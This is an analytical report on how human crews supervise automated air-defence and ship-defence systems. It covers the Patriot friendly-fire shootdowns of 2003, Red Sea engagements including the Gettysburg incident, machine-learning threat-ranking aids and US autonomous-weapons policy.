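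The computer used four clues: whether the aircraft was in a safe corridor, its altitude, its IFF reply and its radio frequency. Each was right 60 per cent of the time. A fifth clue, which the computer did not use, was the side of the screen the aircraft came from, since the enemy's airbase lay off to the left and the friendly one to the right. This clue was right 76 per cent of the time, but the participants had to work out its value for themselves.

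Each person tried three arrangements:

- Manual: the screen showed every aircraft as unknown, and the person identified all of them.
- Override: the computer labelled every aircraft friendly or hostile, and the person could reverse any label.
- Screening: the computer labelled an aircraft only if at least three of its four clues agreed, and left the others for the person.

Under low load, six aircraft were on the screen and a new one appeared every 11 seconds. Under high load, there were 15, with a new one every 4 seconds. Chinnis and colleagues concentrated on aircraft for which the computer's clues split two against two. The computer could only guess at these, while a person who followed the fifth clue would be right 76 per cent of the time. Each person's score was how often he or she followed that clue.

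| Arrangement | Best choice made, low load | Best choice made, high load | Correct identifications this implies, high load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 74.6% | 61.3% | 56% |
| Override | 71.7% | 64.5% | 58% |
| Screening | 72.2% | 70.9% | 61% |
| Computer alone (calculated) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column is calculated from the reliability of the fifth clue. If *p* is the share of best choices, the share of correct identifications is 0.76*p* + 0.24(1 − *p*). The arrangements therefore differ only about half as much in the share of aircraft correctly identified as in their scores.

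At low load, people improved on the computer by about the same amount however they shared the work. At high load they still improved on it, but only screening kept the full benefit. This may be because screening kept the pace manageable. In the simulation, the computer's clues split evenly for about 35 per cent of aircraft, so a new "unknown" appeared roughly every 11.6 seconds under screening at high load. People had to deal with aircraft at almost the same rate in the manual arrangement at low load, when they did well.

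The comparison between screening and override matters most for weapons, because a veto is a kind of override. The evidence for this comparison is also weaker. The difference at high load had a significance level of 0.074, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05, whereas screening beat manual work at 0.005. Chinnis and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Override was also at a disadvantage because the computer marked its 50-50 guesses with the same symbols as its well-supported identifications, so people had to reread the clues to find out which labels needed checking.

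The scores also leave out the most dangerous kind of error. For about 20 per cent of aircraft, three of the computer's four clues pointed one way, while its remaining clue and the fifth clue pointed the other. A person who followed the fifth clue would have been right about 58 per cent of these aircraft, against 42 per cent for the computer. Under screening, the computer would have labelled them without referring them to a person. Chinnis and colleagues do not report how often people corrected such labels. The experiment therefore gives fair evidence that people can help a program with the cases it flags as uncertain, but almost none that they can catch its errors in the cases it does not flag.

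Patriot was already in service by then. Its automatic identification similarly added up weighted scores for factors such as IFF, speed and altitude. Chinnis and colleagues wrote that the officer in charge could change the weights or override the result, "but is not likely to do so in most cases". Crews had told them that they were bored in the fully automated mode and lacked confidence in it.

### Displays and rules on ships

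After the *Vincennes* shootdown, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress to study how teams in the combat information centre make decisions and how displays and training could help them. The results from 1985 suggest that one use for such a display is to mark tracks with conflicting evidence, which the large screens in *Vincennes* did not do.

More crews would soon need this kind of help, because the navy was extending rule-based engagement to ships without Aegis through SSDS and the Advanced Combat Direction System, a successor to NTDS. An SSDS crew may have far less than the minute that Chinnis's participants had for each aircraft.

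The track scores that Thomas and colleagues described keep SSDS from firing automatically at a doubtful track, without relying on a supervisor to catch it. But they protect only against tracks that don't correspond to a real object. A real, friendly aircraft that meets the conditions of an engagement rule will get an excellent score. In 2003, Patriot had one accident involving a false track and another involving a real friendly aircraft that met the conditions of a rule.

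### Patriot's inherited automatic mode

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how Patriot came to have an automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on the system for more than 35 years and was a technical reviewer of the Chinnis report. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator consents, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes the engagement. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

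One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space, in a war where hardly anyone would have worried about a mistaken launch. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. The automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun. When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the mode.

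That changed when the army upgraded Patriot to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to handle each step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew hit one. In his account, the army was overconfident after the war. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

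Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing that partly supports his view. According to the briefing, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

### A Tornado that fitted the rule for a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It was the second aircraft of a pair and had just begun its descent from about 17,900 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the Tornado displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for their battery. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

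The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. Patriot's software classified a target as an anti-radiation missile by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because programmers had set them to cover the many such missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

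The invented doctrine statement in the Aegis section had the same weakness, since its criteria matched a friendly fighter with a broken transponder. The Tornado's transponder was also faulty. Ground crew had found it working before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The board's best explanation was a power failure that would have given no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches, and the crew had no reason to use the procedures for flying without IFF.

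The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on teaching them to spot false alarms. They were also poorly placed to question the symbol because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

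They had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but the missing codes may have made no difference, because a power failure could have stopped the Tornado's transponder from replying in any mode.

The ministry's summary does not name the engagement mode. It says the crew launched the missile after a decision, which suggests that the launch required their consent. Hawley's account of what happened next, however, implies that units had been using automatic mode. In either mode, an operator had roughly a minute to prevent the shot, and everything the operator could see supported firing.

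US Central Command reached a narrower conclusion. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators concluded that the crew had fired in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement, and its officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but listed those rules among the causes. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account explains more, because a broken transponder only removes a reason not to fire, while an overly broad rule explains why Patriot classified a descending jet as a missile.

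### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Hawley reports that they ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own radar seeker as it approaches the target. With no ballistic missile there, the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

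The Aegis demonstration that Scharre watched followed much the same sequence, but everybody in the room knew what turning the key would do. The Patriot director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Because of the safeguard added after the first accident, an ordinary order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

An army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight, judging that he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight. The director and the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them, and Hawley doubts they knew they were engaging an aircraft at all.

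Hawley's account is more detailed than the official summary, but it comes from only one person. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Secretary, says that Patriot had classified one of the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and doesn't mention interference. It also warns that there was often too little data to tell exactly what had failed. A check on track quality like the one in SSDS might have prevented the launch if Hawley is right about the false track, but probably not if the software misclassified a real aircraft.

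### Two mistakes in 11 engagements, or in 41,000 flights

Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion. The Defense Science Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and calls Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot also hit two coalition aircraft, which account for 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. The mistakes look very rare, however, when measured against the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew.

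Both figures are right, and the second helps to explain the first. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very reliable classifier produces a high proportion of false alarms. If it mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights, alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the alarms would be false. A crew who had heard that the system was 99.99 per cent accurate would not know this. The rule to trust the symbol on the screen made sense for a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft in the sky, but the board concluded that it did not suit Iraq.

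The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control through new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to fix its encrypted IFF, which had performed very badly. It wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and called for Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft to share tracks properly.

Giving operators more control is harder than it sounds. The board expected future wars to involve simultaneous missile and aircraft attacks, which would increase the crew's workload just as they were being given more to do. Jorgensen and Strub's operators struggled when they had to handle eight aircraft. Chinnis's participants did best when the computer narrowed down what they had to look at, which is different from having authority over everything.

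### Hawley's argument about expertise

Hawley had been expecting something like the 2003 accidents. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994), he warned that operators who only monitor a computer lose track of the situation and let their skills decay, so they are slow to notice trouble and act on it. He thought that supervisors needed continuous, meaningful work with the system, but admitted that nobody knew how to provide it without giving up some of the benefits of automation. One idea was to let operators hand tasks to the computer when they were busy and take them back later, though managing these handovers would itself add to their work.

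That report appeared nine years before the shootdowns, so his diagnosis isn't merely hindsight. He cautions that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error people will make, but not when or how often.

His central claim is that a more automated system needs a more expert crew, although people often assume the reverse because the computer does most of the work. An operator who works by hand learns the system by using it all day. A supervisor has to understand the same air battle and also how the software reaches its conclusions, and has to intervene mainly in rare, strange cases that ordinary drills do not cover. For example, the order to bring launchers to ready would have been harmless in manual operation. To see the danger, the director had to know what the software would do with a ready launcher in that mode.

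Hawley called an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system", because the person at the console approves whatever the system recommends. He found the army's training too short and too reliant on drills, which crews passed by following a procedure correctly rather than by asking whether the track made sense.

Hawley also holds that people are very poor at staying alert through long periods when nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study of the accidents, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. If the weakness is in human attention, better training may not fix it. Hawley partly concedes this, writing that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this work, and that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

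Chinnis's participants were novices, yet after practising on 250 aircraft they were using a clue that the computer ignored. They made decisions steadily and were told at once whether each was right, whereas Patriot crews had neither regular decisions nor immediate feedback. This suggests that the conditions of the job matter at least as much as the length of the training course, which fits what Hawley wrote in 1994 better than a call for more training does.

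The accidents also had causes that more expertise would not have removed. Tighter limits in the software would probably have saved the Tornado even with the same crew at the console, and a clearer interlock on the launchers might have saved the F/A-18. Hawley would probably reply that fixing known faults leaves the unknown ones. He reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when tests of later Patriot software departed from the script.

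He would keep the automatic mode, because operators who insist on checking everything could be overwhelmed in a mass ballistic missile attack. He regards too little trust in the machine as a failure as well.

### What the army answered

The army's public reply was mostly about equipment. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) began with Patriot's record of destroying nine out of nine Iraqi missiles, and expressed regret for the deaths. It listed satellite radios to connect battalions with higher headquarters, and software that better classified objects and matched tracks. It also said that Patriot's operators "receive extensive training".

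Hawley also credits the army with accepting that the system could be wrong, adding more oversight of decisions to fire, and using cases like those of 2003 to teach crews how to query a classification. But by 2017 it had not made the training much longer, and it still routinely moved people to new posts before they became really proficient. The 2004 statement gives no training hours or test scores to compare with his account.

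After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, made the most drastic change. It barred crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot crew launched again during the invasion. The rule protected friendly aircraft, but it could have led to deaths if Iraq had fired more ballistic missiles, because crews often have no time to ask. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

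## Automated ship defence in combat, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began launching drones and missiles towards Israel. The next month they started attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea, and US and European warships spent more than a year defending the shipping and themselves. Few Aegis crews had faced a real anti-ship missile before, so the US Navy had based its radar settings and engagement rules largely on simulations and test firings.

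### Slow drones and very fast missiles

On 19 October 2023 the US destroyer *Carney* shot down four cruise missiles and 15 drones in about ten hours. By late December 2024 the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times, according to a navy investigation cited in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, commander of US surface forces, said in January 2025 that his ships had fired about 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles (two versions of the Standard missile), 20 missiles of other types, and 160 rounds from their five-inch guns.

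Crews had minutes to respond to a slow drone. The Houthis also fired ballistic missiles at ships, a threat no navy had faced in combat before. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told CBS in February 2024 that a captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot at an incoming missile.

At least one ship had to use its close-in gun. In January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely*'s Phalanx shot down a cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship, US officials told CNN. At 300 metres per second, the missile was five or six seconds away, so the crew's important decision was the earlier one to make the gun ready to fire. The officials did not explain why no longer-range weapon had stopped the missile.

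Rules written for fast missiles could not cover all of this, and lowering their minimum speed to include drones also brought in slow friendly aircraft, as in the hypothetical Aegis example. Of the campaign's two best-known misidentifications, one involved a surveillance drone and the other involved jets returning to a carrier.

### From recorded attacks to new settings

Analysts had already suggested changes to US Navy ships' self-defence and radar doctrine after studying a smaller series of attacks off Yemen in October 2016, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Red Sea Combat Generates High-Velocity Learning*. Earlier test firings had taken place off Virginia and southern California, where conditions are easier for the radar.

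From 2023 this kind of analysis became routine. Ships sent recordings of their engagements to the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, whose specialists advised crews on matters such as radar tuning, according to Navy Times' *US Navy updating tactics for sensors, weapons based on Houthi attacks* (2024). USNI News' *Red Sea Combat Experience Helping Refine Surface Warfare Education, Say Navy Leaders* (2024) reports that the destroyer *Mason* alone sent about five terabytes of data. In return, her crew learned how their combat system performed and where it was vulnerable, and received lessons in tactics and doctrine, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *Red Sea experience is changing warfare education* (2024).

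*Carney*'s captain told reporters that navy data analysts in Corona, California, had also supported his crew, according to Janes. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American group, lists the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Lockheed Martin, the main Aegis contractor, among the other organisations involved. It says that tactics specialists sent advice to crews who were still in danger, while a technical team compared how Aegis had reacted with what the threat had done, then proposed software changes.

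Advice on settings could arrive within hours. In Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025), Cooper says the crew of the destroyer *Stockdale* used such advice at least three times in the six to nine hours before the ship came under attack, adjusting both the radar and their tactics. Officials quoted in Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) said that the navy had used its feedback loop 55 times in 15 months and that the process took about 48 hours. Radio networks could carry software updates as well as tactical advice.

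As an additional check, the *Abraham Lincoln* carrier strike group tested some changes to the Aegis software before the navy sent them to ships in the Middle East, according to Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024). An official would not say what the changes did. This arrangement resembles the one that Schmid and colleagues proposed in 2005.

The officers who gave these figures were describing their own programme, and they counted revisions rather than improvements. No Houthi weapon hit a US warship during this period. That is good evidence that the defence as a whole worked, but it does not show how much the revisions helped.

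Frequent changes are also risky because a ship that changes its settings three times in nine hours has little time to test them against ordinary air traffic. The risk is greater if a change affects which tracks the ship may engage than if it only affects where the radar concentrates its search. The navy has not said how many of the 55 revisions were of each kind.

### Hessen and the unidentified drone

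The German frigate *Hessen* joined the European Union's escort mission in the Red Sea in February 2024. On the evening of 26 February, her crew detected a large drone they could not identify. Germany's defence ministry later said the crew had asked allied forces whether the drone was theirs. Nobody claimed it, and the crew fired two SM-2 missiles.

The drone was an American MQ-9 Reaper. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar system malfunctioned. The German press reported at the time that there had been a technical defect and that both missiles had fallen into the sea. The day after the mistake, the crew shot down two hostile drones.

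Because a Reaper is slow, the crew had minutes rather than seconds to decide. They used some of that time to ask allies for information that their own sensors could not supply, as a human decision-maker is supposed to do. But a negative answer is useful only if the people answering know about every friendly aircraft nearby. In this case, the answer removed a reason to hold fire but gave no evidence that the drone was hostile.

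The equipment fault saved the Reaper by chance. The same fault could have left *Hessen* without her main missiles during a real attack.

### A cruiser with failing identification equipment

The Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* was the air and missile defence commander for the carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group, according to the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025). The carrier entered the Red Sea on 14 December 2024, and the cruiser followed four days later. On the night of 21 December, hours after the group's first strikes on Yemen, *Gettysburg* fired at two of the carrier's own F/A-18F jets. One missile shot down the first jet, but its two crew members ejected and survived. Another missile narrowly missed the second jet.

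The navy published a redacted investigation on 4 December 2025. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer, quotes it at length but misdates its release to April 2025.

Three systems should have shown the cruiser's crew that the jets were friendly. The jets carried Mode 5, the encrypted military mode of identification friend or foe (IFF). Link 16 is a radio data link through which ships and aircraft report their own positions and identities. Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), according to the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, combines measurements from several ships and aircraft, including IFF replies, into shared tracks.

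All three had known faults. The watch officer's logbook recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown, when there should have been none. There were five more in the five hours before it. The crew reset the equipment each time but did not report the failures to the group's commanders, whose standing orders called for fully working IFF on every US ship.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists what the operators saw when IFF failed: old replies stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and IFF data did not match the tracks from CEC. Link 16 was down from about 18:15 GMT until just after 21:00, and had dropped out repeatedly before that. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the navy had found "significant degradation" in the systems the cruiser used to share tracks and coordinate weapons.

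Other problems left the crew with even less information. They had reduced *Gettysburg*'s radar coverage because a helicopter was landing, and restored it only shortly before they fired. The radar on the E-2D warning aircraft also had problems. A new watch team took over in the CIC while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

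The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The Houthis had responded to the strikes sooner than expected, so commanders had switched some jets from attack to air defence, which surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain. According to Shukla, the crew had only a couple of printed slides from the planning briefing. The slides left out the fighters' air-defence plan and the ranges at which ships and fighters would hand targets over to one another.

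### Two launches in about a minute

The investigation's timeline gives times in GMT, which is three hours behind local time.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:09 | Two warships each fire at an incoming missile |
| 23:23 | *Gettysburg* detects two tracks approaching |
| 23:24 to 23:25 | She announces by radio that she is engaging the first track, and fires an SM-2 |
| About 40 seconds later | She fires an SM-2 at the second track |
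| Nearly 23:30 | The officer on watch for the strike group has still not ordered her to stop |

Shukla writes that the anti-air warfare coordinator, the tactical action officer and the captain, Justin Hodges, were involved in the cruiser's decision. Hodges decided to shoot in what he believed was self-defence. A spoken announcement and a captain's decision are consistent with an engagement mode that required human consent. As with *Vincennes*, people fired after the combat system gave them a misleading picture or failed to correct one.

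The crew had identified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles. But the first was flying at only 300 knots, about half the speed of a typical sea-skimming missile, and descending through 2,000 feet. The second was five miles behind it at 5,000 feet. The carrier's approach controllers were already talking to the first jet. The investigation concluded that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the aircraft were friendly.

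The invented doctrine statement in the Aegis section would not have triggered an engagement with either jet, because both were above its 1,000-foot limit. A rule to engage anything labelled as a cruise missile would have triggered one in each case.

Wills, an analyst interviewed by the American Homefront Project (2025), compared the shootdown with the *Vincennes* incident and said that what appears on a screen can be deceptive. But the displays had different faults. The *Vincennes* crew could have read the airliner's rising altitude from their consoles. *Gettysburg*'s crew could read the jets' speed and height, but their screens lacked the IFF reply that would normally have identified the jets as friendly.

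### Command by negation, five minutes late

The strike group used command by negation, so *Gettysburg* did not need permission to fire. Someone aboard the carrier had to object.

At 23:25 the group's military lawyer noticed that the supposed cruise missile had a friendly symbol, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the group's battle watch captain nevertheless went almost five minutes without cancelling the engagement or ordering the cruiser to cease fire. TWZ adds that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear other calls to stop.

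The second launch came about 40 seconds after the first, so someone had to object within that time to prevent it. An order given after two or three minutes could still have protected a third Super Hornet, which the crew had targeted but did not fire at.

Responsibility for the air battle was also split, with officers on the carrier controlling the fighters and *Gettysburg* controlling the group's missile defence. Shukla argues that command by negation suits a group whose equipment is working, and that known faults in IFF and the data links called for tighter central control. This is sensible, but central control would also have needed accurate information. The group's commanders did not know how often the cruiser's IFF was failing, and their own watch officer reacted slowly to a mistake that others had spotted. Requiring his permission to fire might have saved the jets, but could have delayed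 the response to a real missile.

### A safeguard that depended on a reply

*Gettysburg* had an automatic check that should have prevented the launches. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes it in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. The system sends a Mode 5 query before any missile shot and does not fire if it receives a valid friendly reply.

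The check can stop a shot only if the reply reaches the program. Eyer writes that three kinds of message were getting stuck in Command and Decision, the computer that applies doctrine statements: Mode 5 replies, the position and identity reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from the operators who identify radars by their emissions. One of those operators had recognised the jet, he says, and pressed a button to report it, but the message went no further. Another operator had received a valid IFF reply before the radar coverage was reduced, but when the jet reappeared, somebody labelled it a missile.

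Eyer wrote before the investigation came out and relied on unnamed sources. The released findings support his account of the faults in IFF and in the Link 16 position reports, but they do not confirm his account of the stuck radar-emission reports or his claim that the navy had known about that fault since 2021.

If Eyer is right about the check, it left the ship free to fire whether a reply was missing or the receiver was faulty. Allowing a ship to fire only while its IFF is working would have repeatedly left *Gettysburg* unable to fire during a week of attacks. A less drastic remedy would be a warning beside the track that IFF had recently failed, so that the captain knew a missing reply meant little. Eyer also says that the ships were under orders to shoot down anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under such an order, a broken receiver could make a friendly aircraft a permitted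 target.

### Blame and repairs

The investigation found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", but that earlier events, some of them outside his control, had constrained him and his team had been unable to help him regain an accurate picture. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

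The navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little training together, a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough, and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention software. Good evidence supports the training explanation, since the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up.

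Yet officials told TWZ that the navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The IFF problem also affected ships other than *Gettysburg*, including some that were not cruisers, and the navy was still fixing the backlog of software faults nearly a year after the shootdown.

Independent testers had already observed deficiencies in 2014 when Aegis and Patriot queried aircraft using Mode 5, according to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)*, although the details are classified and may concern different faults. In March 2025, a test aboard *Chosin*, a cruiser of the same class as *Gettysburg*, revealed problems with Aegis and CEC. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, which covers that test, also rates one recent version of Aegis as not operationally suitable because of low reliability and availability, and reports continuing concerns about the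 stability of display and radar software.

The software probably explains why the jets lost their friendly identity, but not why the crew mistook an aircraft descending at 300 knots for a cruise missile, or why the outgoing watch did not tell the next one that IFF was failing. A better handover would have been the quickest remedy that night, because people aboard already knew about the fault.

The navy revised radar settings and tactics against Houthi attacks within days, but the identification faults that endangered its own aircraft persisted. Analysts had a recording of each Houthi attack to study, but they learned of the identification faults only if somebody reported them, and *Gettysburg*'s crew had stopped doing so.

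Captain Hodges handed over command on 30 January 2025. Air Force Times treats this as a removal, while The Washington Times says he had completed a standard two-year tour, which fits his start in February 2023. The navy has kept its disciplinary decisions private. According to Shukla, it cut back flying sharply after the shootdown and tightened its missile-defence procedures.

### Machine-learning aids for the operations room

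By then, Britain had tried another way to help crews rank threats. In May 2021 the Royal Navy tested two programs, STARTLE and SYCOIEA, aboard the frigate *Lancaster* and the destroyer *Dragon* during a missile-defence exercise off Scotland. The targets included supersonic missiles.

STARTLE, from the British company Roke, monitors the air picture and alerts operators to tracks that may be dangerous. SYCOIEA, from the IT company CGI, ranks the threats to one ship or a group of ships and recommends a weapon for each threat. Sailors make the decisions, as they did with NTDS, which performed a similar function in 1961.

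The navy said that SYCOIEA could help a team choose a weapon faster than its most experienced operators could, and a sailor aboard *Lancaster* said he had identified missiles more quickly than usual. The announcement gave no rates for missed threats or false alarms, so it is weak evidence that the advice was good. It called both programs artificial intelligence but did not say how much either had learned from data. The term can cover written rules and conventional optimisation as well as machine learning.

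The distinction matters to a crew that has to predict what a program will do. People choose the conditions in a written rule. A learning program adjusts its own numbers until its scores match a set of past tracks that people have labelled hostile or friendly. A very small, invented example would be

*z* = 0.01 × speed in knots − 0.0002 × altitude in feet + 2 if there is no IFF reply − 6,

with danger = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), which gives a score between 0 and 1.

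| Track | Speed | Altitude | Friendly IFF reply | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 580 knots | 16 feet | No | 0.86 |
| Friendly fighter, IFF failed | 450 knots | 800 feet | No | 0.58 |
| Jet returning to a carrier, IFF failed | 300 knots | 2,000 feet | No | 0.20 |
| Hostile drone | 100 knots | 500 feet | No | 0.04 |
| Jet returning to a carrier | 300 knots | 2,000 feet | Yes | 0.03 |

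The program correctly ranks the missile first, but it ranks the hostile drone below the returning jet with failed IFF because the program's numbers suit fast missiles. A written rule with a high minimum speed has the same weakness, though it is harder to spot when no limit is written down.

The crew can still inspect the formula because it has only three inputs. They can see, for example, that a missing IFF reply adds as much to *z* as 200 knots of speed. A neural network may have many thousands of weights, and the effect of a missing reply can depend on everything else about the track. Operators can feed the network sample tracks and see how it ranks them, but they cannot read off a boundary as they can with a 400-knot limit.

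If a crew lowers a written speed limit from 400 to 350 knots, the change affects only tracks between those speeds, whereas retraining a network can change the order of any two tracks, including ones unrelated to the new data. Engineers could rerun recorded battles to look for unwanted changes, but doing so thoroughly would be hard for a fleet that revises its settings every eight days.

Written rules can be hard to predict too. Aegis operators struggled to work out how their statements affected one another. A learned ranking might do better on unusual combinations of speed, height and route. Depending on its training data, it could have taken into account that the returning jets in the *Gettysburg* incident were too slow to be cruise missiles. But in recordings from ships with working IFF, nearly every friendly aircraft would have replied, so a program trained on them would learn to treat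 silence as strong evidence of an enemy.

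## How the naval record is used in the debate over autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

When governments began debating autonomous weapons in the 2010s, warships had for more than thirty years carried guns and missiles that could fire on their own. The US Defense Department wrote an exception for such weapons into its policy. Critics cite air-defence accidents, at sea and on land, as a warning about future autonomous weapons.

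### Directive 3000.09 and the exception for ship defence

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Scharre (2023) annotates the revised text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He led the working group that drafted the original directive, and his book on Aegis and other systems appeared six years later.

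The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also lets a person end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find them, rank them and time the shot. The Congressional Research Service observes that the directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role and not by how sophisticated the technology is.

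Under these tests, Aegis is semi-autonomous in Semi-Auto or Auto SM, because the crew approves each shot. In Auto-Special it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, as is Phalanx in automatic mode. Writing the doctrine statement doesn't count as selecting targets, because the definitions require the operator to choose particular targets, such as a specific flight of enemy aircraft, and a rule like "any air track faster than 400 knots" describes a general class.

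Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but ship defences usually don't. They fall under an exception for operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or with too many weapons for people to handle. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review, and their targets must be materiel, meaning equipment. A crewed aircraft is also equipment, so this limit does not necessarily protect an airliner or a friendly jet.

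The 2012 version of the directive already allowed onboard defence of crewed platforms, as long as the weapon did not select people as targets. The 2023 revision added networked defence, in which the weapon need not be aboard the ship it protects. It also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Kallenborn, an analyst quoted by Breaking Defense, thought this made it easier to develop armed robots. The revision also changed "human operator" to "operator" in its definition. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that this makes little difference, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

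The directive sets no minimum time for an operator to intervene. Phalanx locks on at about 5 nautical miles and opens fire at about 2, so the crew has roughly 32 seconds to recognise a friendly jet approaching at 340 knots and stop the gun. Whether this is enough depends on what the crew can see and whether anyone is watching.

Outsiders cannot easily check how officials apply the policy. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

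### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It also calls for faster adoption of AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update.

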